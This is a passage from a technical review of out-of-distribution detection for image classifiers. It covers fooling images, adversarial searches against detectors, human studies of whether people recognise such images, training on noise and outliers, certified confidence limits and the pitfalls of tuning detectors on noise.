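Zhao and colleagues repeated the test after retraining each network to be less confident on a set of extra images, a method called Outlier Exposure. MSP now flagged between 2.92% and 30.57% of the fooling images. They probably reused the old images, because MSP would almost certainly still have flagged none if new ones had been evolved to 99.9% confidence. The experiment therefore seems to show what happens when the classifier changes after the search. Their own detector's detection rate fell from 100% to 68.13% on one network, the SVHN VGG-16.

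The hardest test is to search against the detector itself for OOD images that it accepts. This measures whether the search can find any, and how much effort that takes.

### Searches against the detector

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, applied such a search to recognisable images instead of abstract patterns. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and looked for images of house numbers and faces that a detector would accept. One version of the search could rotate, shift, scale and shear a real image, and another could change its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A third used an image generator that was trained on the OOD set and controlled by 64 numbers.

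The search needs only the detector's score. At each step, it makes a small random change and keeps it if the score rises. If the score falls by d standard deviations of the ID scores, the search still keeps the change with probability e⁻ᵈ, or 37% when d = 1. Accepting some lower scores helps the search escape local maxima. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps each and used the highest-scoring image from each search.

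Six detectors had an AUROC above 99% on the original house numbers. The table shows how their AUROC changed.

| Detector | Basis of the score | Original | Rotated or shifted | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Distance in classifier features | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| SNGP | Uncertainty of a Gaussian-process layer | 99.4% | 76.1% | 89.2% | 48.8% |
| ATOM | Classifier trained on difficult outliers | 99.6% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
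| Outlier Exposure | MSP after training on outliers | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| ROWL | Classifier with extra background classes | 99.7% | 67.5% | 96.9% | 65.9% |
| CSI | Several measures of self-supervised features | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

The original AUROC values differ by half a percentage point, but the values on generated house numbers differ by more than 70 points. CSI did best, probably in part because its training used similar image changes. Still, it gave one generated house number a higher score than about 31% of the real CIFAR-10 test photographs. With faces instead of house numbers, CSI's AUROC fell from 89.0% to 48.4%.

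Each image in the last three columns is the best of 2,000 attempts, so the figures show how much worse a detector can do when someone chooses images to fool it. They don't estimate performance on ordinary rotated or recoloured pictures. The type of search also affects the results. Rotations and shifts considerably weakened even the three detectors trained to resist tiny pixel changes.

A search against one detector often produced images that fooled others of a similar kind. Mahalanobis distance also failed on images found by searching against several other detectors, but Outlier Exposure and CSI each detected the images that best fooled the other. Using two very different detectors might therefore help, but only against searches that don't target both at once.

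OpenMax was vulnerable to a more direct attack. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) first tested it on two evolved fooling images and two uniform noise images, with GoogLeNet as the classifier. OpenMax labelled all four "unknown", while the softmax classified them as a coral reef, a coil, velvet and a window screen. The researchers then used gradients to alter each image's pixels until its logits resembled the average logits of a chosen class.

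When the attacks aimed for a high logit in the target class and low logits elsewhere, OpenMax assigned the altered images to that class in 73% to 82% of attempts. The success rate rose to between 94.7% and 98.2%, about the same as for softmax, when the attacks aimed for the class averages that OpenMax uses. The altered noise was almost indistinguishable from the original, with an average similarity score of 0.999 out of 1.

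Bendale and Boult had proved that OpenMax accepts only a limited region around the training data, as measured in logits. The attack doesn't contradict the proof, which doesn't limit the images that can produce logits in that region. They had also hoped that an image with the right pattern across all classes would look like its class to a person, but the altered noise images are counterexamples. Rozsa and colleagues stopped each search as soon as the target became the top class, so OpenMax may have accepted some of these images with low confidence. It accepted one altered photograph of a stingray as a goldfish with only 28.9% confidence. A stricter confidence threshold would have rejected that image, but continuing the search could have raised its confidence above the threshold.

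### Photographs altered until people can't recognise them

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested detectors on photographs that the classifier still labels correctly after large changes. These images are not evolved from scratch. Each starts as a real image that the classifier gets right, and a gradient search changes it while preserving the label. For a photograph x with label y, the search minimises

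loss(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε

The loss is low when the classifier gives x′ its original label with high confidence. The condition keeps the new image at least a distance ε from the photograph.

On CIFAR-10, Borji increased the distance to 16. Spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, this distance changes each value by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is as large as the standard deviation of uniform noise. The images looked like coloured noise, but a ResNet-18 classifier still gave every image its original label with almost 100% confidence.

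In a small pilot study, five people recognised 85% of the original images but 8% of the images at a distance of 16, for which they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. With only 12 judgements at that distance, the percentages are imprecise, but the fall is too large to be chance. These images kept some information about the class, since a separately trained VGG-11 classifier labelled 48.5% of them correctly, compared with 14.5% of photographs with equally strong random noise added. True fooling images are supposed to contain no ID object, and this result makes it doubtful that these images meet that condition.

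With thresholds set to accept 95% of unaltered images, MSP and the energy score flagged 0% of the altered images at every distance. The search maximises confidence, which explains the MSP result but not the energy result. The energy result implies that the top logit stayed at a normal level or rose.

Mahalanobis distance, measured on the features before the last layer, flagged 100% of the altered images, even at a distance of 1. At that distance, the average change is only about five of the 255 brightness levels, and people still recognised 88% of the images. Recognisable photographs are still in-distribution, so many of these detections are false alarms, although Borji treats them as successes. The detector seems to respond to how the search changes the features rather than to the loss of a recognisable object.

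A detector based on cosine similarity to the nearest training images flagged none of the altered images, so their features point in much the same direction as those of real images. The search may make the feature vectors unusually long, which would affect Mahalanobis distance but not cosine similarity. That would explain both results, but it is a guess because Borji doesn't report feature lengths.

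Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance, multiplied by a weight λ, to the loss so that the search would target the detector. The altered images stayed about 12 away from the originals.

| Weight λ | Original label kept | Flagged by Mahalanobis | Flagged by MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 34% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 1% |

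A weight of 0.001 reduced detection from 100% to zero without affecting the label. The images also passed a second Mahalanobis detector, which Borji had fitted on different data, so an attacker doesn't need the exact detector. A detector that used an earlier layer still caught 22% of images made with λ = 0.01, but it caught none once its distance was added to the search. Training against small adversarial changes didn't stop the images from evading detection either.

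One detector, which used a separate covariance matrix for each class, caught none of the images from the targeted search when its threshold was set on images not used to fit it. Borji had first set the threshold on the same images used to fit the detector. With that threshold, it flagged every altered image, but it also flagged 77% of new, unaltered images.

The initial success of Mahalanobis distance also depended on the network. In a test on ten ImageNet classes, it flagged almost all the altered images on a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. On a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only 1% at a distance of 1 and 50% at a distance of 16, even though the search wasn't designed to evade it.

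## What people see in fooling images

A detector is wrong to accept a fooling image only if the image contains none of the classifier's classes. Nguyen and colleagues called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but Zhou and Firestone (2019) pointed out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that researchers often made such claims without testing them.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that some evolved images are recognisable to someone who knows the label. Their examples include a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a digital clock, a bagel, a strawberry and a monarch butterfly. They thought people who didn't know the labels would not assign the CPPN images to those classes.

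### Objects that people bred on PicBreeder

People produced the recognisable CPPN images on PicBreeder by repeatedly selecting images. According to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), the site showed a visitor 15 images in each generation and, if the visitor chose several, crossed them. Visitors could publish a result, and others could continue from it.

A search guided by a classifier can stop at a few stripes, while a person trying to evolve a butterfly continues until the picture looks like one. People see objects in some CPPN images even without selection. In *Assessing aesthetics of generated abstract images using correlation structure* (2021), some participants reported seeing objects, animals, cars or faces in images made by CPPNs with random weights.

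The PicBreeder images also show how a detector could flag an image for its drawing style rather than for lacking a known object. Nguyen and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network with an extra class for fooling images, then gave it 70 recognisable PicBreeder images. The network put 45 of them in the extra class. The researchers counted these as correct because the images came from CPPNs. For an OOD detector, any of the 45 that showed one of the thousand ImageNet classes would arguably be a false alarm.

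### Guessing the classifier's label

Zhou and Firestone tested people on 48 CPPN images evolved to fool AlexNet. They recruited 200 participants for each experiment, and between 161 and 185 remained after exclusions. They told participants that a machine had labeled each image and asked them to guess the label. Given the machine's label and a random label from the other 47 images, participants chose the machine's label 74% of the time and preferred it for 45 of the 48 images.

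Participants did less well when the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for an image that it labelled "bagel". In another version, participants saw all 48 labels at once. For 63% of the images, AlexNet's label was among the five that people chose most often, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. The results hardly changed when the question was simply "What is this?", with the same 48 labels.

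Another experiment used eight directly encoded images that look like static. Participants saw a label with five photographs of that class and chose the static image that best matched the label. They chose the right one more often than chance for all eight labels. Zhou and Firestone noticed that these images often have a small "object" near the centre, visible on very close inspection. They concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify such images.

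Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how the original paper summarised agreement. It mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which doesn't show how much better they did. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing gives one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the machine.

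They therefore calculated the average share of images on which a participant chose the machine's label.

| Choice offered | Chance | Participants above chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74.2% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 61.6% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's | 2.1% | 88% | 10.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 90% | 10.0% |
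| Eight static images for one label | 12.5% | 81% | 29.0% |

The 335 participants who chose from 48 labels each agreed with AlexNet on fewer than half the images. In the guessing version, the label people chose most often differed from AlexNet's for 75% of the images.

A rough calculation suggests that people mostly succeeded by ruling out bad labels. If they knew the right label for some images and guessed at random on the rest, 74% agreement when choosing between two labels would mean they knew it for 48% of the images, but 10% agreement when choosing among 48 labels would mean they knew it for only 8%. The images were the same in both cases, so many of them must contain clues that help rule out a random wrong label without identifying the right one. For example, an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, but it could be many other things.

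### Harder alternatives and different images

Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments with 200 participants in each. They first asked participants to choose among four labels for each of ten of the 48 images. The alternatives to the network's label were either random or shared a visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the similar alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% of the time with similar ones, where chance was 25%. The network had more than 99% confidence in its label with all of these alternatives available.

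The researchers picked the similar labels by eye to make the task difficult, so 28.5% is no more natural a measure of agreement than 74%. But if an image plainly showed a volcano, people would choose "volcano" whatever the other labels were.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which image represented a class. For each of the ten classes, a separate group chose the most and least typical of five evolved images. When the alternative labels were random, agreement was well above chance for the most typical images and below chance for the least typical, although the network was equally confident in both. So even if one image evolved for "penguin" looks like a penguin to people, other images evolved for that class may not.

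With ten labels to choose from, people agreed with the classifier about 26% of the time for ImageNet fooling images, but close to the 10% expected by chance for images evolved against a digit classifier. Among the digit images, agreement was slightly above chance for those encoded with CPPNs and at chance for those encoded directly. Dujmović and colleagues also used gradients from AlexNet and ResNet-18 to make images that look like TV static. Participants saw three at a time and tried to find the one made for a given class, but they did no better than chance overall, and they did not identify any single image significantly more often than chance.

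The last experiment used 20 evolved images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. If people and these networks relied on similar features, these images should be easier for people to label too. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when they were similar. Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. An OOD test doesn't need so broad a conclusion, and the networks they tested date from 2020 or earlier, but their results do show that people can't reliably identify the class in most of these images.

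### Naming, choosing and judging presence

These experiments tested whether people and networks see images alike, so neither shows whether an image is OOD. A person might name an object without prompting, pick the classifier's label from a list, or judge whether an object is actually there. Only the last judgement, made for every class the classifier knows, bears directly on the OOD label.

If people can name what an image shows without being given labels, that is good evidence that it depicts something. Failure to name it proves little, since many people couldn't name an indigo bird in a clear photograph. Zhou and Firestone thought their participants probably couldn't easily have identified the classes without label options. Dujmović and colleagues asked 20 people to suggest three labels for each image in the last experiment, but used the answers to select the similar alternatives.

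Asking people to pick an image's label from a list is informative mainly when they fail. If an image plainly showed a robin, nearly everyone would choose "robin", so performance at chance is strong evidence that no robin is visible. Performance above chance is weaker evidence that the object is visible, because a few matching colours can be enough to produce it. But an image isn't necessarily OOD when people reject the classifier's label, since they may see a different ImageNet class, such as a table lamp in an image the classifier labels "volcano".

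An image can strongly resemble an object without appearing to be that object. Zhou and Firestone give the example of a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it is one. In *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026), a study of the animals people see in clouds, subtle changes to the images more than doubled the match between the animals a model predicted and those people saw. Viewers could presumably report a rabbit and still know they were looking at a cloud.

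In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) came closest to testing whether people see a class as present in an image. They started from uniform noise and used gradients to find images that two classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as 3 and 7. Participants then rated the probability that each class was present, from 0% to 100%. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, so people could rate every class at 0%. Thirty people rated digit images and sixty rated images made with CIFAR-10 classifiers.

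The images generally looked meaningless when both classifiers had ordinary training, but when one of the pair was a generative model of digits, the result was almost always a recognisable digit of the class chosen for that model. A search that starts from noise and seeks high confidence can therefore produce a recognisable object, depending on the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the model that best predicted people's ratings had learned both to classify images and to give ID images a high value of what this report calls the energy score. No model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the other participants' average ratings did.

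Golan and colleagues used the ratings to compare models, but researchers could ask the same question to check an OOD test set. Later studies mostly went back to having people choose from a fixed list of categories. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* tested images that produce the same activity as a photograph at some stage of a network. People had to assign each image to one of 16 categories and often couldn't recognise it. Any detector that uses only the activity at that stage or later ones must give such an image the same score as the photograph. If people see no object in the image, accepting it as in-distribution is a real error.

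Reznik and colleagues offered 60 participants two labels per image, with a choice of "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing" for each, but no way to answer "neither". Participants chose the same label as most of the others about 86% of the time. This shows strong agreement about which label fits better, but people could also agree that an image looks more like a lion than a race car when it shows neither. Borji included a "cannot tell" option, but only in a pilot with five people.

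### How secure the OOD label is

Random noise hardly needs a human check, because the chance that it contains a recognisable object is negligible. A check matters slightly more for static-like fooling images, some of which have faint objects at their centre, and most for CPPN images.

Dujmović and colleagues selected their 20 images from what appears to be the same set that PyTorch-OOD distributes. The first author first looked through the set for images that really were examples of their class, in order to exclude them. The PyTorch-OOD loader does not check for such images.

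Whether a fooling image counts as OOD also depends on the classifier under test. A CPPN image that looks like a strawberry is a doubtful OOD example for an ImageNet classifier, but a good one for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no strawberry class. A plain vertical bar is a doubtful OOD example for a digit classifier, because it may be a valid 1.

Whether a recognisable CPPN image of a strawberry "contains" a strawberry depends partly on the definition. The image doesn't come from the same source as the training photographs, so a detector meant to flag any unusual input should flag it. But under the definition used here, a clear drawing of a strawberry is at best a borderline OOD image, so a detector that accepts it has not clearly made an error.

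The effect of recognisable images on a result depends on their share of the set, r. If a detector accepts a share a of the whole set, its acceptance rate on the images without an object is between (a − r)/(1 − r) and a/(1 − r), with limits at 0% and 100%. With r = 5% and a = 8%, the true rate could be from 3.2% to 8.4%, so a small difference between two good detectors may not show that one is better. But if a is 100%, the true rate is also 100%, whatever r is. Doubtful labels therefore can't explain why MSP accepted every fooling image in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

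The 48 most-studied images don't provide a reliable estimate of r for the full set, because they are a small selection and participants never judged whether an object was present. A proper check would mix fooling images with photographs and random noise, hide the target labels, ask whether any object is present, and compare the objects people report with the classifier's classes. Participants in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues made about 200 judgements in 20 minutes, at $12 an hour. At that rate, five judgements for each of 10,000 images would take about 83 hours and cost about $1,000. The real cost would probably be higher, because looking for any object is harder than choosing between two labels.

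Labels for other artificially altered images also need to be checked against what people see. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people often fail to classify adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images, so scoring networks against the original labels can make them look further from human performance than they are. For fooling images, the simplest remedy is to report results on recognisable images separately instead of counting every acceptance as an error.

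## Training and tuning on noise and on fooling images

Researchers have tried to make classifiers less confident about fooling images by training them on evolved images or random noise. This usually changes how a classifier responds to similar images, but a new search can often still find images that fool it.

### An extra class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against a trained network and added them to the training set as a new "fooling image" class. Half of these images came from the last generation of a run and half from the first, before the search had made any progress. The team then trained a second network on the enlarged set and evolved new images against it.

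On MNIST, the researchers repeated the retraining until they had 15 networks. The last one trained on 60,000 digits and 19,000 fooling images, but evolution could still fool it. Of the 14 retrained networks, 12 gave new fooling images a median confidence of at least 97.4%. The median was lower for the fourth and seventh networks, at 72.5% and 76.1%, but rose to 97.6% for the fifth and 99.96% for the eighth. The error rate on real digits stayed at about 1%.

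These medians don't show how many images a detector would accept. A digit classifier is almost certain about most real digits, so an MSP threshold that accepts 95% of them could be above 97.4%. In that case, the detector would flag at least half of the images evolved against the second network. But each search stopped after 200 generations, and a longer one might have raised confidence further.

On ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered the median confidence on new CPPN images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The fooling class had 9,000 images, about seven times as many as a typical ImageNet class, and without this imbalance retraining didn't prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. This seems plausible, since a handwritten digit is little more than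 a few smooth strokes.

This retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the fooling class, apparently because of their drawing style. The first-generation images in its training set encouraged this because they had little in common except the way they were drawn. The fall to 11.7% therefore shows resistance to another CPPN search, but is little evidence of resistance to static-like images or images made by gradient ascent.

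An image with a confidence of only 11.7% might still pass an MSP detector. The original network mislabelled 42.6% of the photographs, and its median confidence on those was 33.7%, so about a fifth of all photographs had a confidence below 33.7%. The threshold that accepts 95% of photographs must therefore be below that, and it could be close to 11.7%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Gupta and colleagues repeated this kind of retraining in 2025 with 10,000 fooling images but changed only the last layer of each classifier. The table shows the median confidence that new searches reached before and after retraining.

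| Classifier | Search | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN, original budget | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| AlexNet | Direct, extended | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN, original budget | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct, extended | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN, original budget | 79.48% | 75.42% |
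| ViT-B/16 | Direct, extended | 99.49% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61% | 99.99% |

For CPPN images on AlexNet, the median fell by only seven percentage points, compared with 76 in the earlier experiment. The most likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues retrained the whole network. If only the last layer changes, a fooling image still produces the same features as before, and retraining can only move the flat borders between classes in feature space. The earlier training set also included first-generation images, which may have helped.

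Retraining clearly succeeded only for ResNet-50 against directly encoded images, where the share of classes that the search could fool fell from 96.4% to 35.4%. Images that look like static may all have similar features in ResNet-50, as random noise does, so a single boundary could separate the region where the search starts. SPOOF, which starts from a black image, still reached 99.72% on the retrained ResNet-50. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the retraining blocked one way of finding fooling images without removing the others.

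SPOOF could make 150,000 queries per class against the retrained classifiers but only 50,000 against the originals, so its results before and after retraining don't reflect equal effort. Gupta and colleagues found that retraining delayed the search. But all three final medians are higher after retraining, so an attacker needs at most three times as many queries to reach the original median. At 100 queries per second, 150,000 queries take 25 minutes.

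### Penalising confidence on chosen inputs

A classifier can also learn to be unsure without an extra class. In the paper with the ReLU theorem, Hein and colleagues proposed a method called CEDA, which adds a penalty for confidence on noise images z to the usual loss on training images x with labels y:

mean of −log p_y(x) + λ · mean of log maxₖ pₖ(z)

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term is lowest when every class has a probability of 1/K.

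CEDA only penalises confidence on the noise images that it samples. As Goodfellow and colleagues found, a network can make no errors on random noise and still be fooled after one gradient step. Hein and colleagues therefore also proposed ACET, which looks for the point u near each noise image where the network is most confident, and penalises the confidence there:

mean of −log p_y(x) + λ · mean of max over ‖u − z‖ ≤ ε of log maxₖ pₖ(u)

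Hein et al. reported that ACET greatly reduced confidence far from the training data and hardly affected test error. But the trained network is still a ReLU network, so its confidence must approach 100% if an image is scaled up far enough. At best, training can ensure that this rise happens only outside the range of valid pixel values.

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks and co-authors introduced in 2019, penalises any departure from equal probabilities on a set of outlier images x′:

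mean of −log p_y(x) + λ · mean of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

With ten classes, an outlier that gets 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a penalty of 4.15. The penalty is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets 10%.

The CEDA penalty has little effect on a network that is already overconfident on outliers. If the network's confidence on an outlier is 99.99%, the slope of the penalty with respect to the top logit is only 0.0001, so training hardly changes that logit. The slope of the Outlier Exposure penalty in the same case is about 0.9. In principle, Outlier Exposure is therefore better for repairing a finished classifier, while CEDA works best when used from the start of training.

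The choice of outliers also affects detection. According to *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Outlier Exposure improved detection and calibration by replacing generated images with real, diverse ones. Hendrycks and co-authors also tried making outliers by adding Gaussian noise to training photographs, but on complex data this didn't teach the network to detect other kinds of outlier. A network can satisfy a penalty on noise by detecting large differences between neighbouring pixels, which doesn't help it detect a smooth picture of an unfamiliar object.

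A network can also become less confident on noise without training on any outliers. Mixup training blends pairs of training images and their labels, so the network should predict 70% dog and 30% truck for an image blended in those proportions. *On Mixup Training* (2019) tested it on a classifier for STL-10, a set of photographs with ten classes, using Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. With mixup, the classifier's confidence separated noise from real photographs almost perfectly.

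The comparison method was temperature scaling, which ODIN also uses. It gave lower confidence than mixup on photographs of unfamiliar classes but noticeably higher confidence on noise. Judged by average confidence alone, temperature scaling would therefore look better on photographs and mixup would look better on noise, but mixup had the higher AUROC on both.

### Random noise before real data

In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) trained networks on noise before any photographs. Each input was new Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each label was picked at random from the ten classes, regardless of the input, so the networks couldn't learn to predict it.

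The best it can do in this situation is to give every class a probability of 10%. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the expected loss on a noise image z with a random label is

−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(z)

which is exactly the Outlier Exposure penalty. The difference is that the noise comes first and then disappears, instead of accompanying the real data throughout training.

After this phase, the networks' confidence was close to 10% not only on noise but also on photographs from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Cheon and Paik then trained them on subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared them with networks that had skipped the noise. They measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, by sorting predictions into ten bins according to confidence:

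ECE = Σₘ (Bₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

ECE is the expected calibration error, Bₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and N is the total number of predictions. If half of the predictions have 90% confidence but 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, ECE is 10%.

Pretraining on noise lowered ECE at every network depth and training set size tested, with the largest gains for deep networks and small training sets. In the main comparison, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was significantly different from zero without pretraining (p < 0.001) but not with it (p = 0.432). Ten networks are too few to conclude that the gap had vanished.

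The detection test used CIFAR-10 as ID data, SVHN as OOD data and plain confidence as the score. Pretraining raised AUROC with p < 0.001 across ten networks. If there were ten pretrained and ten non-pretrained networks, the pretrained one must have had the higher AUROC in at least 90 of the 100 possible pairs. The improvement was therefore consistent, but the p-value doesn't show its size.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that training on noisy outliers doesn't help a network detect other outliers. One possible explanation is that a network that has learned nothing else can satisfy the noise task by making its logits small for every input, which also lowers its confidence on photographs. A network that is also learning real classes can't do this and has to treat noise as a special case. If only small initial logits mattered, setting the last layer's weights and constants to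 zero would work just as well, because every input would then start at exactly 10% confidence.

Cheon and Paik call random initialisation the underlying cause of miscalibration. KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, a press release about the research, says more cautiously that it may be a fundamental cause. The cautious claim fits the evidence better. Conventionally initialised networks were also better calibrated with more training data, so initialisation can't be the whole explanation. The networks were small, with two to six fully connected layers of 256 units, and Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they didn't test the method in real applications or on benchmarks.

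### Certified limits on confidence

ACET searches near a noise image for the point where the classifier is most confident, but a stronger search might find a point with even higher confidence. Certified methods instead calculate an upper limit on confidence that holds throughout a region. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein applied this idea to OOD detection in 2020.

Their method uses interval arithmetic. If every pixel value can change by up to ε, each input is an interval instead of a single number. A unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, must have an output between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this calculation layer by layer bounds the differences between logits, and therefore the confidence. If no logit can exceed any other by more than 0.5, a ten-class classifier's confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻⁰·⁵), or 15.5%.

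The calculated limit is often much higher than the true maximum, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for units sharing inputs. If two units both output x₁, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The error tends to grow with each layer, so the training has to keep the calculated limits small. To get a guaranteed AUROC, we replace each OOD image's confidence with its calculated limit. The detector's actual AUROC can't be lower than this for any changes to the OOD images within the allowed range.

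Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein later reduced the burden on the classifier by adding a separate, certified network that estimates the probability q that an image is ID. The combined probability of class k is

q · pₖ + (1 − q)/K

If the certified network guarantees that q is at most 5% in a region, a ten-class system's confidence there is at most 5% + 9.5% = 14.5%, however confident the ordinary classifier is.

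A certificate covers only the region around one image. With ε = 0.01, another random noise image of 32 × 32 pixels has practically no chance of falling in the same region, because all 3,072 of its values would have to be within 0.01 of the first image's values. But if every image in a large random sample of noise gets a certificate, nearly all other noise of that kind would get one too.

A certificate for random noise doesn't cover the fooling images that SPOOF produces, and neither does one for the black image that SPOOF starts from. SPOOF can change a black pixel to full brightness, which is 100 times the change allowed when ε is 0.01.

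### Choosing the settings on noise

Researchers can fit a detector to its test images even if the classifier never sees them in training. They have to choose the detector's threshold, and many detectors have other settings, such as ODIN's temperature and perturbation size. If they choose these on noise, a good score on more noise shows only that the settings work on noise, not that the detector generalises to other OOD images.

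Noise is also so different from photographs that it gives little guidance about where to set a threshold. Suppose ID photographs score at least 0.9, photographs of unfamiliar objects score 0.7 and noise scores 0.2. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.9 separates noise from ID photographs perfectly, so tuning on noise gives no reason to prefer 0.8, which flags every unfamiliar photograph, to 0.5, which accepts them all.

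Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed a test that uses three datasets to avoid this problem. They fit the detector to separate the first dataset, of ID images, from a second dataset of outliers, then tested it on a third dataset with a different kind of outlier. They used each outlier dataset, including uniform and Gaussian noise, for fitting in some trials and for testing in others. They used equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

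A network trained directly to separate the ID images from one outlier dataset was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset. A test with only the first two datasets would not have revealed this drop.

The new protocol also changed how established detectors compared. A simple method that measures the distance from an image's pixels to the nearest training image had a higher average accuracy than MSP. It worked well on small, simple images such as digits but was barely better than guessing on larger photographs. PixelCNN++, a generative model, sometimes did worse than guessing. MSP and ODIN worked better with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 was the more accurate classifier on average.

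ODIN kept its lead on larger photographs, but its average accuracy was below 80%. This is much less impressive than the results Liang and colleagues reported after tuning ODIN on images from each OOD test set. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Shafaei and colleagues report accuracy, while Liang and colleagues mainly report FPR95 and AUROC. Shafaei and colleagues also averaged each detector's results over 308 combinations of datasets, so their rankings don't show which detector would do best if all were tuned on noise alone.
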